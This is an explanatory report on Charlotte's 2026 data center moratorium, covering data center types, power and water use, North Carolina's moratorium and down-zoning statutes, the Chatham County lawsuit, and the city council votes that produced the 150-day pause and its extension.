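# Charlotte's 11-Month Extension of Its Data Center Moratorium

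## Data centers in Charlotte and who regulates them

On October 26, 2026, the city council of Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously to keep refusing applications for new data centers until October 18, 2027 at the latest, as Turner reported in *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (2026). The vote extended a 150-day moratorium that the council had adopted on June 8. A moratorium is a temporary refusal to accept, process or approve one kind of development application.

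A data center is a building that houses computers for storing, processing and sending data, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. People use data centers when they join video calls, stream films or open photos saved to the cloud. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the shift from the 1990s, when most people kept their programs and files on floppy disks, CD-ROMs or their own hard drives, to servers reached over the internet. Hospitals, schools and businesses now rely on those servers too, so many data centers have backup power and duplicate equipment to keep them running through an outage. A data center usually has a staff of only 20 to 50, according to a city presentation cited in Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026).

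AI is one of several reasons developers want to build many more data centers. Scott, a policy analyst at the Rockefeller Institute of Government, also lists cryptocurrency and cloud storage in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026). But AI has led developers to propose larger projects, because it often takes far more computing power than older uses. Rob Cox, an energy researcher at UNC Charlotte, told the public radio station WFAE that until now companies had built most new data centers "for storing grandma's pictures at some level", and that the shift to AI was only beginning (*North Carolina data center developers are moving hyperscale projects forward at hyperspeed*, 2026).

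Power requests to Duke Energy, the region's electric utility, grew almost overnight from tens of megawatts (MW) to as much as 1,000 MW for one project, according to REBIC's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026). The guide comes from NAIOP Charlotte, a commercial real estate association whose members have an interest in data centers being built. According to Axios, 1,000 MW would supply about 750,000 homes. Requests overstate what companies will build, though. Cox pointed out that a developer may apply in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia at once to see which can provide power fastest.

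### Edge, colocation and hyperscale

People in the industry sort data centers into three kinds. An edge data center is a small site close to its users, which shortens the distance data has to travel. A colocation data center is a building shared by many customers, which in Charlotte are often banks. A hyperscale data center is a very large campus, usually for a single technology company or for AI work. In June, city staff gave a council committee a list of the four projects then under way or awaiting a decision, and the list included all three kinds. The table compares the figures from the City of Charlotte (2026) with the power ranges in the industry guide.

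| Kind | Usual power (REBIC) | Charlotte project | Floor area | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.05 to 5 MW | American Tower, Hood Road | up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW |
| Colocation | up to 100 MW | Digital Realty, Uptown | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW or more | PowerHouse, University City | 1,250,100 sq ft | 300 to 500 MW |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW or more | Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | 2,340,000 sq ft, plus offices | 400 MW |

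The hyperscale campuses are bigger and also need more power per square foot. The edge and colocation projects both need about 75 watts per square foot, compared with about 170 for Moores Chapel Road and between 240 and 400 for PowerHouse. Floor area alone is therefore a poor guide to how much power a data center will need from the grid or how much heat its operator will have to remove.

None of the four was operating in June. The Charlotte Post (2026) reported that Flexential, a Colorado company, owned two operating data centers in the city. The city's question-and-answer page and its June and August presentations include no total for operating data centers. Any total would depend on how small a facility can be and still count, since the city's description of a data center starts with "an IT closet in an office building".

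State and national counts are also approximate. WFAE reported about 100 data centers in North Carolina. The World Resources Institute, a research organization that worked with the city on a study of data center impacts, counted just over 3,900 nationwide in late January 2026, while Axios reported more than 4,000 in May. The difference may be due to new construction or different definitions of a data center.

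Estimates of their power use differ too. WFAE, citing the Electric Power Research Institute, reported that data centers accounted for up to 3% of the state's energy demand, while Duke Energy told Axios that they made up less than 1% of its peak electric demand. The two figures use different measures and cover different territories. WFAE's source expects the statewide share to more than double by 2030, and Duke expects data centers to account for about 10% of its electricity sales by then.

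Among older data centers near Charlotte, the one whose size is best documented is Meta's in Forest City, west of the city, which opened in 2012. It used 30 MW in 2024, a tenth of the low estimate for PowerHouse. City staff cited this kind of increase in size, from Charlotte's existing data centers to those being built, as one reason for the first pause.

### Cooling with water or with electricity

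RTI International, a North Carolina research institute, points out that nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. The operator has to move that heat outdoors around the clock.

One way to cool a data center is to evaporate water. Evaporation removes a lot of heat with little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. The other way is closed-loop cooling, in which the same liquid circulates between the servers and a set of chillers, and the heat passes into the outside air through heat exchangers. This loses almost no water, but it uses more electricity on hot afternoons, when the fans and refrigeration equipment have to work harder. In the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), city staff told the council's planning committee on August 3 that designs that use less energy tend to use more water, and vice versa.

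The industry guide is more optimistic, describing closed-loop cooling as bringing daily water use close to zero and treating the argument about water as nearly obsolete for new buildings. That may well be right about the water a building draws from the city's pipes. But the passage leaves out the extra electricity that closed-loop cooling requires. Many power plants also use water, so some of the water saved at the data center is used at power plants instead.

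Water use varies widely with a data center's design, as two North Carolina sites show. City staff told the council that PowerHouse could use as much as 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, about what 4,000 homes use, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026). Meta's Forest City site used about 4 million gallons in all of 2024, which PowerHouse would use in a little over three days at its summer peak.

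Size explains much of the gap, but not all of it. Forest City's total is about 360 gallons a day per megawatt, while PowerHouse's peak is 2,400 to 4,000. The exact ratio is unreliable because it compares a yearly average with a hot-day maximum. Still, the two places have similar weather, so the choice of cooling system probably explains part of a gap that wide.

### One definition for every size, and building by right

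Charlotte's rules for land and buildings are in its Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), which replaced the old zoning ordinance on June 1, 2023. The UDO's term for a data center is "telecommunications and data storage facility", defined as any facility that only employees enter and that houses computer systems for sending and receiving information. The definition lists telephone switching systems, cloud storage and server farms as examples, but under the UDO's general rules the term is not limited to them.

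The definition doesn't specify floor area, power or water use. A 3 MW building on Hood Road and a 400 MW campus on Moores Chapel Road therefore count as the same land use, and on a plain reading, so does a telephone exchange. Staff seem to have recognized how broad the definition is. In June they proposed that the moratorium exempt facilities that mainly serve the internal operations of a business, hospital or government body.

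Charlotte's UDO already defined data centers when the city passed its moratorium. Staff compared the city with twelve other North Carolina towns, cities and counties that had passed moratoriums, and none of the twelve had defined data centers beforehand. The definition limited Charlotte's options, because the UDO also sets the zoning districts where each defined use may go, and a state law against down-zoning (a zoning change that reduces what an owner may build or how the land may be used) makes such permissions very hard to take back.

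In those districts an owner could build a data center by right, meaning the existing zoning already allowed it and the project needed permits but no council vote or public hearing. Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* counted eight such districts before the pause, without naming them, and added that they included land next to homes and in Uptown, the city's central business district. Government Technology carried a report in April that Charlotte had no regulations specific to data centers. The city's zoning determined where they could go, but the projects themselves had to meet only general standards for things like height, setbacks and screening.

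Where the zoning does not allow a data center, the owner must ask the city council for a rezoning, which changes the rules for a particular piece of land and is often tied to a specific site plan. American Tower needed a rezoning for Hood Road, where the land was zoned for houses. The site plan that the City of Charlotte approved for PowerHouse in 2023 allows up to 2.5 million square feet of data center space, plus an electric substation. The developer's current plans are smaller, at 1.25 million square feet in the city's June list and up to 1.5 million in Axios' reporting.

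According to the staff list, the council approved rezonings for both hyperscale campuses, PowerHouse in 2023 and Moores Chapel Road in 2025, which account for nearly all the megawatts. Of the four projects, only the 12 MW building in Uptown was going up by right. Press coverage in the spring nevertheless focused on building by right. Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* used PowerHouse as its example and called Hood Road one of the rare cases in which a data center needed the city's approval. Building by right did allow projects to go ahead without a council vote, so concern about future projects was reasonable.

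### Who controls what

The city itself regulates land use, noise, water service, wastewater and stormwater. Besides general zoning standards, it has rules for preserving trees and protecting the watersheds that supply drinking water. It can issue a violation when sound exceeds the limits in its noise ordinance, which are stricter near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities. These limits matter for data centers because their cooling equipment runs continuously and operators periodically test backup generators. Charlotte Water, the city's utility, requires a water impact study from every large user and makes developers pay for the upgrades their projects need.

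Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, regulates air quality. A data center needs an air quality permit from the county, mainly because generators that burn fossil fuel emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The city cannot change air quality requirements without state or federal authorization. County inspectors also issue the certificate of occupancy, which confirms that a finished building meets the codes and is fit to use.

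The state controls the building code, so city staff concluded that Charlotte cannot require a particular cooling system, such as a closed loop, to save water or electricity. The city can still ask an applicant for a water conservation plan. State legislators also decide how far a city may go in pausing development or changing its zoning.

The council has even less control over electricity. Duke Energy supplies it, and the state utilities commission regulates what Duke builds and charges. When Duke wanted new gas generators at its Buck plant in Rowan County, it had to ask the commission for permission. Duke also sets terms for its large customers. According to the industry guide, it now makes data centers pay for the substation work they need, and new contracts may include minimum bills and a requirement to use less power in an emergency.

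Customers across the state share the remaining costs of a bigger grid, so a family beside a data center pays no more for them than a family a hundred miles away. The guide offers this as reassurance, but it doesn't address the concern that everyone's bills will rise. Duke says that growth will, over time, mean lower costs than customers would otherwise face.

For the same reason, Charlotte could not do much about its residents' power bills through zoning alone. Duke told Axios in May that it was tracking 7,600 MW of data centers in its service area, including 5,000 MW already under construction. The four Charlotte projects total at most 915 MW, about an eighth of the 7,600 MW.

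## The state law that limits pauses and zoning changes

Two state statutes limit what Charlotte can do about data centers. General Statute (G.S.) 160D-107 governs how a city adopts a moratorium, how long it can last and which projects it cannot stop. Session Law 2024-57 bars down-zoning without the owner's consent, so a city can pause applications to write new rules and then be unable to adopt some of them.

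### Adopting and extending a moratorium

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* gives the state's cities and counties the power to pause development. The power covers any "development approval required by law", which includes zoning permits, site plan approvals and building permits. A local government cannot use it to give itself time to write new rules on housing. In *Hit the Pause Button* (2023), Adam Lovelady of the University of North Carolina (UNC) School of Government gives two typical reasons for a pause: growth has exceeded water and sewer capacity, or a high-impact industry is interested in a place whose ordinance doesn't address it. Charlotte only partly fits the second, since its UDO already covered data centers.

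The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but the length must be "reasonable in light of the specific conditions" behind it and no longer than the government needs to resolve them. Of the twelve other moratoriums that City of Charlotte staff listed in June, eight ran for a year, and the shortest, Durham's, ran for 60 days. With the extension, Charlotte's could last a little over 16 months.

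The procedure also depends on whether the pause exceeds 60 days. For a pause of up to 60 days, the governing board must hold a public hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days beforehand. A longer pause, or an extension that brings the total to 61 days or more, must meet the notice and hearing requirements of G.S. 160D-601, the section on adopting and changing development rules. The board can skip the hearing if there is an "imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety", but that exception appears only in the sentence about short pauses. On a plain reading, a city that wants a 150-day pause must hold a hearing even in an emergency.

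The ordinance itself must include four written statements when the board adopts it:

1. the problems that make the moratorium necessary, the alternatives the government considered, and why it found them inadequate;
2. the approvals that the moratorium covers, and how stopping them will address the problems;
3. an end date, and why the moratorium needs to last that long;
4. what the government will do during the moratorium, and on what schedule.

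That schedule matters if the government later wants to extend the moratorium. It can do so only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" that it proposed in the original ordinance, and only if "new facts and conditions" warrant an extension. The new ordinance must include all four statements again and identify the new facts and conditions. Charlotte had to meet these requirements in October.

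The test requires more than good faith. A council that worked honestly but skipped a feasible step from its own schedule would fail it, and so would one that finished every step but could point to no new facts. The test also gives a city a reason to promise few steps at the outset, although doing so makes the moratorium's original length harder to justify. The statute doesn't specify how new or how important a fact must be.

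Anyone "aggrieved" by a moratorium can ask a state court to block its enforcement. Courts must expedite the hearings and give these cases priority, including on appeal. The local government must show that it complied with the procedural requirements "of this subsection". That subsection has no such requirements for local governments, so the legislature presumably meant the whole section. Even on that reading, the law is unclear about who must prove that a moratorium is too long.

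### Projects a moratorium cannot stop

The statute exempts five classes of project:

- a project with a valid building permit outstanding;
- a project whose application for a special use permit (case-by-case permission for a use that the zoning allows only on conditions) the government has accepted as complete;
- development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, which protects an owner's right to build a particular project despite later rule changes;
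- development on which someone has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier, valid approval;
- a subdivision plat, or map dividing land into lots, that the government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the moratorium.

Most of the exemptions depend on a document and its date. The spending exemption is much harder to apply, because officials or a judge must decide how much money is substantial, which approval the developer relied on, and whether that approval was for the same project.

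None of the five exemptions applies if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. The section doesn't define such a threat, but a city would struggle to show that a data center's future demand for water or power is an imminent one.

A developer who submitted a complete application before the moratorium took effect, but who fits none of the five classes, has to wait. If the rules change in the meantime, the developer can choose between the old and new versions when the city starts processing permits again, a right state law calls permit choice. A moratorium can therefore delay such a project without subjecting it to the new rules. Charlotte's staff told a council committee on June 1 that moratoriums cannot apply retroactively to projects the city has already approved.

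### The 2024 ban on down-zoning

Session Law 2024-57 began as Senate Bill 382, which was mainly known for setting aside more money for disaster relief in western North Carolina and taking powers away from the governor. The zoning ban was the last provision in the 131-page bill, according to the NC League of Municipalities' *Legislators Override Veto, Enact New Zoning Prohibition* (2024), which called the provision detrimental. Governor Roy Cooper vetoed the bill on November 26, 2024, and the legislature overrode the veto on December 11, according to the legislative staff's summary in the North Carolina General Assembly's *S382* (2024). The ban took effect that day and applied retroactively to zoning rules adopted after June 14, 2024, according to a law firm's alert in the National Law Review, *New Year Resolutions Triggered by Senate Bill 382*.

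State law already prevented a neighbor, for example, from initiating a down-zoning against an owner's wishes, but it let the local government do so. *Limits on "Down-Zoning"* (Lovelady, 2024) shows that the legislature struck out the exception for amendments "initiated by the local government". Now nobody may initiate, enact or enforce a down-zoning amendment without the written consent of every owner whose property is its subject.

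An amendment counts as down-zoning if it lowers the density of development allowed on the land, reduces the uses allowed there, or creates a nonconformity on land outside a residential district. A nonconformity is an existing use, lot, building or site feature that no longer meets the rules.

Removing data centers from the uses allowed in an industrial district reduces the permitted uses of every parcel there. The city would need each owner's signature, even from owners who have never considered building a data center. If one owner refused, the city would have to leave that owner's land out or drop the amendment. Until mid-2024, Charlotte's council could have made the same change by an ordinary vote.

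Two opinion pieces in the Carolina Journal disagree about the down-zoning ban. *New NC law protects property rights by limiting local down-zoning* supports it, arguing that it protects against local overreach, makes zoning more predictable, and may help with housing costs. *NC's down-zoning ban*, written after more than a year under the law, objects that it goes well beyond curbing abuse, keeps local governments from fitting land-use rules to their communities, and harms smaller towns most. The housing argument has little to do with data centers, but the predictability argument is relevant because a developer may pay more for industrial land precisely because a data center is allowed there. However, the ban protects every use allowed in a district equally, even one the council allowed when data centers were far smaller. A bill summarized by the UNC School of Government would repeal the provision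 and restore the earlier law.

### An example: one owner of industrial land

Suppose a company owns 40 acres in an industrial district where zoning allows data centers by right. It has a small data center at one end, 100 feet from the property line, and hopes to build a much larger one on the rest. The table applies the three tests to rules a city might consider. The figures are invented.

| Possible new rule | Effect on this owner | Is consent needed? |
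|---|---|---|
| Remove data centers from the district | One permitted use fewer | Yes |
| Allow data centers only after a rezoning | The by-right use is gone | Yes |
| Require a special use permit | The use stays on the list, but the owner needs case-by-case approval | Probably |
| Allow only data centers under 100,000 square feet | The larger building becomes impossible | Probably |
| Require a 400-foot setback for all data centers | The existing building becomes nonconforming | Yes |
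| Require a 400-foot setback for new buildings only | Less room to build | Unclear |
| Tighten the city's general noise ordinance | Cooling equipment must run more quietly | No |
| Allow data centers in an additional district | None | No |

The law's wording leaves some answers uncertain. A new setback doesn't remove a use, but a very deep one could leave so little room that the owner could argue the city had lowered the density. The noise ordinance is legally safer because the ban covers amendments to "zoning regulations or a zoning map", and a general limit on sound amends neither.

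The law compares the uses allowed after an amendment with those allowed under the land's "previous usage", which could mean its previous zoning or how it was actually used. If it means actual use, the company's empty acres might have less protection. Charlotte's staff took the broader view, telling the committee in June that the law "does not allow changes to current by-right classifications". That would rule out the special use permit as well as outright removal.

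The city has much more leverage where the zoning doesn't allow data centers. The owner then needs a rezoning, as American Tower did for Hood Road, and the council can refuse or negotiate. The ban does not help that owner, because the city isn't taking away an existing right to build a data center.

### The lawsuit against Chatham County

The suit against Chatham County, in central North Carolina, tests both statutes. On February 11, 2026, the county's commissioners unanimously approved a moratorium of up to a year on permits for data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mining. Chatham County (2026) announced that the moratorium covered its unincorporated areas. On April 23, a land developer, ECO TIP West, sued in the county's superior court. The developer wanted to build a data center of about 750 MW, partly for cryptocurrency mining, in an industrial park of more than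 400 acres. The data center would need about four-fifths as much power as Charlotte's four projects combined.

ECO TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026) gives the developer's account. In October 2025 the company needed proof of its zoning to keep its place in Duke Energy's queue for power. County planners confirmed in writing that data processing was allowed by right on the land because public water and sewer were available. On January 20 the county manager told the commissioners that a moratorium could not affect any active applications or projects because there were none. The manager suggested six to eight months, and the commissioners settled on a year. They set the hearing for February 11, the earliest date that met the notice rules and that all of them could attend. The company filed a site plan at 3:09 that afternoon, before the vote. A week later a county planner removed the plan from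 the review agenda.

The complaint has nine claims, two of them for legal fees. One challenges the ordinance itself. State law required the county to describe the alternatives it had considered and explain why they were inadequate, but the ordinance recorded only that the county had looked for alternatives and "found none". This seems to be the developer's strongest argument against the moratorium as a whole, because the omission is clear from the text and the county must show that it complied.

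ECO TIP's argument about the ordinance's wording is weaker. The moratorium was to expire "no later than February 11th, 2027, or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]". ECO TIP reads this as a pause on approving regulations, which the statute doesn't authorize. The more natural reading is that the pause ends on that date or when the county approves new rules, whichever comes first.

The developer also says a year is too long. County staff had planned four months of study and six to eight months to amend the zoning ordinance, but ECO TIP says the amendment could take less than 90 days. It also objects that the county based the moratorium on water and electricity use, neither of which the county controls. The objection about water would be weaker against Charlotte, which runs its own water utility, but Charlotte has no more control over electricity than Chatham does.

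The down-zoning claim has the widest consequences. The 2024 law forbids a local government even to "initiate" a down-zoning without consent. ECO TIP argues that Chatham did this by adopting a moratorium in order to write rules that would end by-right approval. If courts accept this argument, any North Carolina moratorium that covers by-right land could be vulnerable, including Charlotte's. The obvious defense is that G.S. 160D-107 allows pauses for writing new rules, and that a study can end in rules that take no use away. That defense is weaker for a city that has announced it will end by-right approval than for one that has said it is studying noise limits.

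ECO TIP's remaining claims concern its own project. It says it spent $11,313,768 in reliance on government approvals, which would make the project exempt and give the company vested rights, a legally protected right to finish under the old rules. The sum is substantial, but what it paid for is more open to dispute. Besides the October letter, the complaint lists 21 approvals from local and state agencies, all from 2022 and 2023, for work such as demolition, grading, water mains and a driveway. Most industrial tenants would need the same work, so the county could argue that the company was preparing an industrial park and not yet a data center.

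The company also claims permit choice because it filed its site plan before the vote. It argues that waiting for the moratorium to end would make that right meaningless. But under G.S. 160D-107, permit choice applies "when permit processing resumes", so a developer who waited would still get the old rules. ECO TIP seeks damages too, claiming that the county violated its constitutional right to due process. If the county loses, it might also have to pay the company's legal fees, because a state court must award fees against a local government that violates an unambiguous limit on its authority or denies permit choice.

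The county said little in its defense before the suit. On March 17 its attorney wrote, without giving reasons, that the planning department had reviewed the company's documents and determined that the project was not exempt. Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* web page describes the moratorium's general purpose as giving the county time to study water and energy demand, noise and pollution before it permits any projects. As of a May news report, the county had not filed a formal response in court (North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026)).

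A state judge has since ruled for the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The ruling's scope is unclear. The headline describes an exemption for one company, which would leave the moratorium in force for everyone else, but the article's summary describes the judge as having "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean that nobody has to obey it. In Charlotte, a single-company exemption would matter mainly to developers who had already spent money on approved projects, while a ruling against the whole moratorium would invite challenges to the city's ordinance itself. Either way, a trial judge's decision in Chatham does not bind a court in Mecklenburg County.

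Amanda Robertson, the chair of Chatham County's board, also spoke on October 28 at an event calling on Governor Josh Stein to impose a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). In Forsyth County, a proposed moratorium failed around the start of October after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

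## April to June 2026: from a refused hearing to a 150-day pause

Charlotte's moratorium grew out of a dispute over the smallest of the four projects on the city's list. American Tower, a Boston telecommunications company, wanted to build a data center on Hood Road in east Charlotte, about a mile from Reedy Creek Nature Preserve. Because the company needed a rezoning, neighbors had a public hearing to prepare for and a council vote to influence.

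### American Tower's plan for Hood Road

The company already had a wireless tower and a small data storage facility on the 58-acre property. Turner (2026) reported in *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte pushes back public hearing* that the company planned to add a data center and sell server space to small and medium-sized businesses.

American Tower's *Overall Rezoning Exhibit* (2026), revised in March, limited the building to 40,000 square feet and 40 feet in height. About 12 acres would be zoned commercial and the other 46 residential, with no development proposed on the residential land. The company was discussing turning about 13 acres of the property into parkland. It also committed to closed-loop cooling. City staff believe Charlotte cannot require closed-loop cooling, but a developer seeking a rezoning can offer it, and the promise then binds later owners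 too.

Residents had influenced the plan. American Tower's *Official Community Meeting Report* describes an online meeting that 50 people attended on December 1, 2025. They asked about utility bills, home values and wildlife, and whether a small data center would lead to a large one. The company's representative, Collin Brown, compared the project to an IT room in an office building and said that anything above 40,000 square feet would need another rezoning. A couple of residents asked the company to keep the back of the property under residential zoning and restrict building there, and the March plan did so.

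Opposition continued after these changes, and by April 17 more than 4,000 people had signed a petition against the rezoning. A smaller online petition, *Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, argued that a data center belonged in an industrial or commercial corridor, where the infrastructure could handle its noise and its water and power use. It also criticized American Tower for promising to use only 2% as much power as a large hyperscale site without giving a figure in megawatts. The city later listed the project at 3 MW, which is 1% or less of what either of Charlotte's hyperscale campuses expects to use, so the company's 2% figure was, if anything, too high.

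The smaller petition also urged the council to support a moratorium on data centers in residential areas, an idea from council member Dimple Ajmera, who lives near the site. The Charlotte branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation went door to door in the neighborhood. Dana Alhasan, a member, said many residents had not heard of the project (Thomae, 2026, *Data center moratorium fever grows across North Carolina*).

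American Tower asked to postpone its April 20 hearing until May 18 to meet with neighbors. About 15 people protested outside the government center on April 20 anyway, according to WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing* (2026). One of them, April Alexander, said a conversation with the developers about protections for the community would ease some of her concerns.

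### The tie vote on April 27

A week after the protest, Ajmera asked the council to hold a public hearing on data centers in general, which it had to do before it could adopt a moratorium. The council split 5–5, according to the Charlotte Observer's account, which Government Technology carried as *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*. Ajmera, Joi Mayo, JD Mazuera Arias, LaWana Mayfield and Victoria Watlington voted yes. Dante Anderson, Ed Driggs, Malcolm Graham, James Mitchell and Kimberly Owens voted no. Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, cast the deciding vote against the hearing.

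None of the opponents quoted in the article defended data centers as they were. Lyles said, "I just don't feel comfortable talking about something without having some research." Driggs thought stopping new projects was right, but objected that the council didn't know which projects were already under way or how a moratorium would affect them. Owens did not want to hear from a room full of people before she understood the subject. She also worried about the message a moratorium would send, and thought driving data centers offshore could put residents at greater risk than having them in suitable places in Charlotte.

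Supporters thought the city had waited too long. Mayfield had raised the subject of data centers in 2023, and Mazuera Arias, whose district includes Hood Road, had approached the city attorney about them when he took office in December. Staff had only recently begun to study the issue seriously, and Lyles said their recommendations were three to six months away.

The eleventh council member, Renee Johnson, was absent. In June she praised the moratorium as "people-first leadership", so she might well have voted for a hearing in April. Her support would have made the vote 6–5, with no tie for the mayor to break.

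By the end of April, at least eleven other places in North Carolina had adopted moratoriums. The table shows the twelve that the City of Charlotte (2026) listed on June 1.

| Length | Place and month of adoption (2026 unless noted) |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Durham (May) |
| 90 days | Brevard (March) |
| 6 months | Kings Mountain (February) |
| Through December 31, 2026 | Wendell (April) |
| 1 year | Gates County (June 2025); Chatham County and Canton (February); Boone (March); Apex, Orange County, Rowan County and Swain County (April) |

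The Observer's article dates the Gates County moratorium to December instead of June 2025. The city's list is also incomplete, since Thomae wrote in mid-June that dozens of local governments had passed moratoriums in the previous six months. One was Hillsborough, a town of just under 10,000 people. It had received no requests for data centers, and nobody spoke at its hearing.

Salisbury, northeast of Charlotte, wrote rules instead. On June 2, at a developer's request, its council changed the development ordinance to let companies apply to build data centers, with limits on size, noise and water use. Charlotte would find that harder to copy because its zoning already allowed data centers by right in several districts, and similar limits there might count as down-zoning.

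### The council agrees to a hearing

Lyles had put data centers on the May 11 agenda for discussion only, but that afternoon the council voted unanimously to hold a hearing. Ajmera made the motion and Driggs, who had voted against a hearing two weeks earlier, seconded it, according to the action record reproduced in tldrgov's *City Council Business Meeting* (2026).

Staff briefed the council that day on data centers and the projects under way in Charlotte, the information Driggs had said was missing. Duke Energy, which could have answered questions about power, was invited but did not attend, Axios reported. Mayfield wanted to know what data centers cost residents and how the city could make the companies cover it, according to WFAE. Ajmera said Charlotte was ahead of other cities in defining data centers but was only reacting in protecting neighborhoods. Mazuera Arias acknowledged that a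 moratorium could bring a lawsuit, as one had in Chatham County, but said "legal risk should not take precedence over human risk".

More than 30 people spoke at the hearing on May 26, and only about five were neutral on or opposed to a moratorium. Ashley Fahey of the Charlotte Ledger, a business newsletter, described the hearing in WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center moratorium* (2026). Many speakers feared higher power bills. The region was in a drought, so water use was a major point of contention, and some speakers objected to data centers near homes and nature preserves. The City of Charlotte's summary of the hearing also lists noise, light pollution, groundwater contamination, extra heat in the city, effects on disadvantaged neighborhoods, eventual dismantling of the buildings, and objections to AI itself.

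Many of the neutral or opposed speakers worked in real estate. They said people depended on data centers for AI and other digital services, and the city should work with the industry on standards before stopping all new projects. They also argued that some of the criticism might be true of hyperscale campuses but not of every data center. That was a fair objection to the proposed moratorium, which made no distinction by size, but a weaker argument against studying the differences.

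On the day of the hearing, WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Bruce Thompson, a lawyer at Parker Poe, had cautioned that a pause could suggest to developers that they were unwelcome.

### The vote on June 8 and what changed members' minds

On June 8 the council unanimously adopted the 150-day moratorium. Johnson told the meeting, "Last year, I used to call moratorium the 'm word.'" Fahey (2026) wrote in *Data center pause highlights growth debate* that the measure was believed to be the first citywide moratorium on new development in Charlotte's modern history.

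Of the five members who had voted no in April, Anderson explained the June vote most clearly. She said data centers were not a new issue, but the city needed time to understand the larger ones, which use more power and water and are often closer to where people live. "We are learning as we go," she said, according to Ramsey's *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*. Driggs had needed less persuading because he had objected in April to the process, not to a pause. In their reports on the June vote, Ramsey, WFAE and Axios do not quote Driggs, Owens or Mitchell on why they changed their votes.

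The research that Lyles had asked for in April was far from finished in June. Opponents had wanted to study data centers before considering a moratorium, but by June the whole council had accepted one as a way to make time for the study. Watlington, who had supported a hearing from the start, said the pause would let members agree on the facts before they argued about policy, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium*. Ajmera made a similar case in her newsletter, in *Why Charlotte Pressed Pause on Data Centers*, writing that she was not against technology or economic development and that the question was whether the city had the right policies to manage data centers.

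Public pressure probably mattered too. Alhasan credited community organizing for the vote. Graham, who is generally seen as friendly to business, said in WFAE's *Charlotte votes raise questions about business influence and 'the Charlotte Way'* (2026) that the corporate community was sometimes "in the passenger seat" and that residents were in some respects driving the city's direction. The article also covered the council's 6–5 rejection of toll lanes on Interstate 77 a few weeks earlier, in which Graham cast a key vote against the lanes after hearing from residents of west Charlotte.

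Rob Nanfelt, head of the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition, saw both votes as part of a shift to the left. He told Fahey he didn't object to a group studying data center rules, but worried about what the council planned to do next. Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's planning commission, thought fear of data centers was the main reason for the moratorium. He said it would be unwise for the council to stop development whenever members encountered something they didn't understand.

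The staff briefing is enough to explain why Driggs changed his vote. It explains the speed of the change less convincingly, because the council learned only a little more in six weeks, while opposition to data centers became much more visible.

### The terms of the pause

The moratorium stopped the city from accepting, processing or approving applications for new data centers. Existing data centers could keep operating, and work could continue on exempt projects.

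Staff had presented their proposed terms to a council committee on June 1. They wanted to exempt an organization's internal computing, but only if data processing for outside users was not a primary service. The environmental group Sustain Charlotte, which supported the moratorium, also wanted hospitals, universities and manufacturers to be able to keep running their own servers. In *Charlotte Needs Time to Get Data Center Policy Right*, the group urged the city to focus on buildings whose main purpose is storing and processing data.

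The proposed exception would depend on whom a data center serves, regardless of its size. A bank could build a data center for its own records, but a developer could not build the same one to rent to banks. American Tower's Hood Road project would not qualify because the company planned to rent out server space. A campus used only to train one company's own AI models would be harder to classify, because the company could describe the training as an internal operation.

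The proposed moratorium would end on November 5, or earlier if the council adopted specific standards for data centers. Chatham County's moratorium also had two possible end points, and the developer suing the county had attacked their wording. Charlotte's proposal was clearer because it would end the moratorium at "whichever comes first".

The City of Charlotte divided the 150 days into two equal phases:

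- **June 8 to August 22:** study the effects of data centers, look at how other communities regulate them, and set up a working group from several departments.
- **August 23 to November 5:** propose any changes to city rules and take them through a public hearing and a council vote.

The city's Office of Sustainability would lead the working group, which included planners, Charlotte Water, the city attorney's office and county public health staff. An outside environmental consultant would do independent research.

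### Which projects it stopped

The moratorium paused only one of the four projects on the city's June 1 list.

| Project | Status | Reason | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, University City | Exempt | Council approved its site plan in 2023 | 300 to 500 MW |
| Digital Realty, Moores Chapel Road | Exempt | Council approved its site plan in 2025 | 400 MW |
| Digital Realty, Uptown | Exempt | By-right project already in permitting | 12 MW |
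| **Exempt projects together** | | | **712 to 912 MW** |
| American Tower, Hood Road | Paused | Rezoning not yet approved | 3 MW |

Hood Road therefore accounted for less than 0.5% of the expected power. It was also the only project the council could have stopped without a moratorium, by refusing the rezoning. The list cannot show how many developers would have applied after June 8, and those applications were the main reason for a pause.

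The city listed the Hood Road project as paused, and WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium* reported that the project's rezoning hearing, by then due on June 15, would have to wait until after November 5. Thomae's statement that Hood Road could go ahead was therefore wrong, as was Sustain Charlotte's expectation that all four projects would be exempt.

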